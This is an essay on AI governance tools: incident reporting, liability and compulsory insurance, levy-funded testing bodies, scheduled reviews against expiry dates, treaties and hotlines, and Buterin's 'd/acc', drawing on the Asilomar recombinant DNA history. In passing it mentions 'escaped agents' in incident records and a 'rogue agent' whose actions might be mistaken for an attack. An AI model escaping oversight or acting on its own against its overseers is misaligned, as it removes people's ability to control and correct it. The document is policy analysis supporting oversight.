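*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) suggests that open-ended standards may be better than fixed triggers, because AI changes unpredictably and regulators need discretion to act without waiting for one particular kind of evidence. This argument is good if the regulator wants to act, but an official who thinks AI catastrophe is a hoax can use the same discretion to do nothing. If a rule has to outlast the people who wrote it, it is probably safer to put a fixed duty in the statute, with tests that a regulator can update only in public and with stated reasons.

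Incident reporting requires little in quiet years and gives officials evidence when a new danger appears. It also serves people who worry about present harms, since the same office can record both wrongful arrests and escaped agents. But companies have reason to prefer a narrow definition of an incident, and the definition in California's SB 53 may not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The public learned of the summer 2026 incidents largely because companies chose to disclose them, and a company under more pressure might not.

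### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes. It can survive a change of government better than most rules because injured people bring the cases and judges decide them, so it doesn't depend on an agency's willingness to enforce it. It also gives a company a reason to be careful before anyone has agreed on a technical standard. At Asilomar, a single evening talk by Dworkin about liability persuaded scientists to be more careful.

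Legal liability is limited because a company can't pay more than it has, and because nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. If a developer worth $10 billion releases a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage, the expected damage is $5 billion. The owners can lose only their $10 billion, so their expected loss is $100 million, or 2 percent of the expected damage.

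Compulsory insurance could close part of that gap. An insurer would inspect the company and charge more for careless practices, but it needs a record of past losses to set a price, and AI has little of one. Insurers faced a similar problem with nanotechnology, and McCray notes that they began estimating what lawsuits might cost while they were still paying asbestos claims.

In September 2026 David Sacks said that AI companies feared enormous liability for a serious cyber-attack, which is some evidence that the threat of liability already influences them. Chris Van Hollen's plan for Congress includes liability for AI harms. But a national law could also weaken liability if it overrode state rules without replacing them.

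### Testers with their own money

An independent testing body gives a government people who can tell a real danger from a marketing claim. Its skilled staff and useful equipment also seem harder to abolish than a slogan. Britain's institute kept studying how to control advanced AI after ministers removed "safety" from its name in 2025, and the American centre also continued testing.

A minister can still cut a government testing body's budget in one year, and rebuilding its team takes much longer. Private testers such as Redwood Research depend on donors instead. METR refuses money from AI companies but still needs their permission to examine unreleased models.

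A levy on developers, fixed in law and paid to a body they don't control, would be a more secure source of funding. A charge of 0.1 percent on the five companies' planned investment would raise about $800 million a year. The tester's funding would then depend on the industry's growth, but not on any one company's goodwill.

The NIH's experience suggests that openness matters as much as the source of funding. The NIH both funded genetic research and oversaw it, which sounds like a conflict of interest. In Fredrickson's memoir, Walters credits the arrangement's success partly to a committee that met in public, published its records and later included more people from outside science. He still sees good reasons to separate funding from oversight in the future.

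### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes lawmakers reconsider a rule that may have become outdated. A permanent limit set at the level of GPT-4, for example, would have become outdated. The European Union tried to prevent this with the AI Act, which *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes as an attempt at "future-proof" regulation that officials can update.

An expiry date favours whoever holds power when the law lapses, or whoever can block a vote to renew it. A safety law that expired in July 2025 would have needed renewal from a White House that was promising to remove regulations. Even reopening a law is risky for its supporters. When European legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, they postponed its rules for high-risk uses.

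A scheduled review is therefore safer than automatic expiry. The law stays in force unless legislators change it, and an independent body has to report whether the law's thresholds still make sense. Such a review would have helped in 1978, when biologists had growing evidence that the rules were too strict but no clear way to act on it. Expiry is more suitable for emergency powers, such as the power to order a model's withdrawal, because the government should have to justify extending them.

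### Agreements between countries

Rival governments can slow down together without either falling behind, but it is hard for each to check that the other has slowed down. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining. An AI treaty without inspections would invite the same behaviour.

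A treaty also depends on the priorities of two governments instead of one. In September 2026, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China. The hotline would be worth having even without a treaty, because it wouldn't require either side to slow down and could keep them from mistaking a rogue agent's actions for a deliberate attack.

Scientists may agree on methods even when their governments disagree on goals. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape recombinant DNA guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. Several industrialised countries later relaxed their rules at roughly the same time. In 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration but kept their testing institutes. Shared tests could therefore last longer than joint declarations, though they would not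 limit how fast anyone develops the technology.

### Building the defences first

Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The approach is meant to avoid the argument about speed by giving accelerationists something to build and people who fear catastrophe better protection before they need it. In an early example from Asilomar, biologists developed weakened bacteria so that they could do riskier experiments in them.

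Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed his own version, "d/acc", in *My techno-optimism*, a November 2023 essay. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He wanted people to speed up work on technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. He argued that citizens who could protect themselves would have less need for a powerful authority to watch everyone. Fear of such surveillance had helped to start e/acc, so Buterin addresses one of the accelerationists' most serious worries while accepting that AI could be catastrophic.

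Both proposals leave open how fast a dangerous technology should advance. Suppose a defence is six years away and the danger it is meant to stop is four years away. If researchers work 1.5 times as fast on the defence, it arrives in time and nobody has to slow down. But if the danger is one year away, they would have to work six times as fast, and slowing the dangerous technology may be the only realistic choice. Buterin seemed to recognise this in January 2025. He preferred liability rules, but said that if stronger measures were needed, he would favour a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

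### Can anyone tell which technologies protect?

Face masks, air filters and systems that look for new viruses in wastewater are easy cases because they protect people even if everyone has them, including terrorists. Whether a technology does this is a useful test, and it explains why pandemic defences appeal to so many people who otherwise disagree about technology.

In AI, work meant to reduce risk often speeds up development as well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research and later helped make chatbots sell. OpenAI also began as a project to protect against the risks of AI. Such mistakes were hard to avoid because the work did offer protection, and how much it sped up AI depended on what competitors did next.

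People also mistake useful technologies for dangerous ones. In 1974, a committee sorting technologies into safe and dangerous would probably have called gene splicing dangerous. Berg notes that it has since produced vaccines and other medicines, and that without it nobody could have read the human genome. A permanent ban would have blocked one of the best defences against the next pandemic. This is a good reason to restrict particular experiments instead of whole fields, and to review those restrictions when new evidence arrives.

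The hardest cases are tools that can both protect and harm. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair them or a thief exploit them. Examining the model isn't enough to classify it, because the result depends on who gets it first and how quickly they act. Early access for trusted defenders, which Trump's June order encourages, is a sensible response, but it will help a bank that can repair its systems in a week much more than a hospital whose software supplier went out of business years ago.
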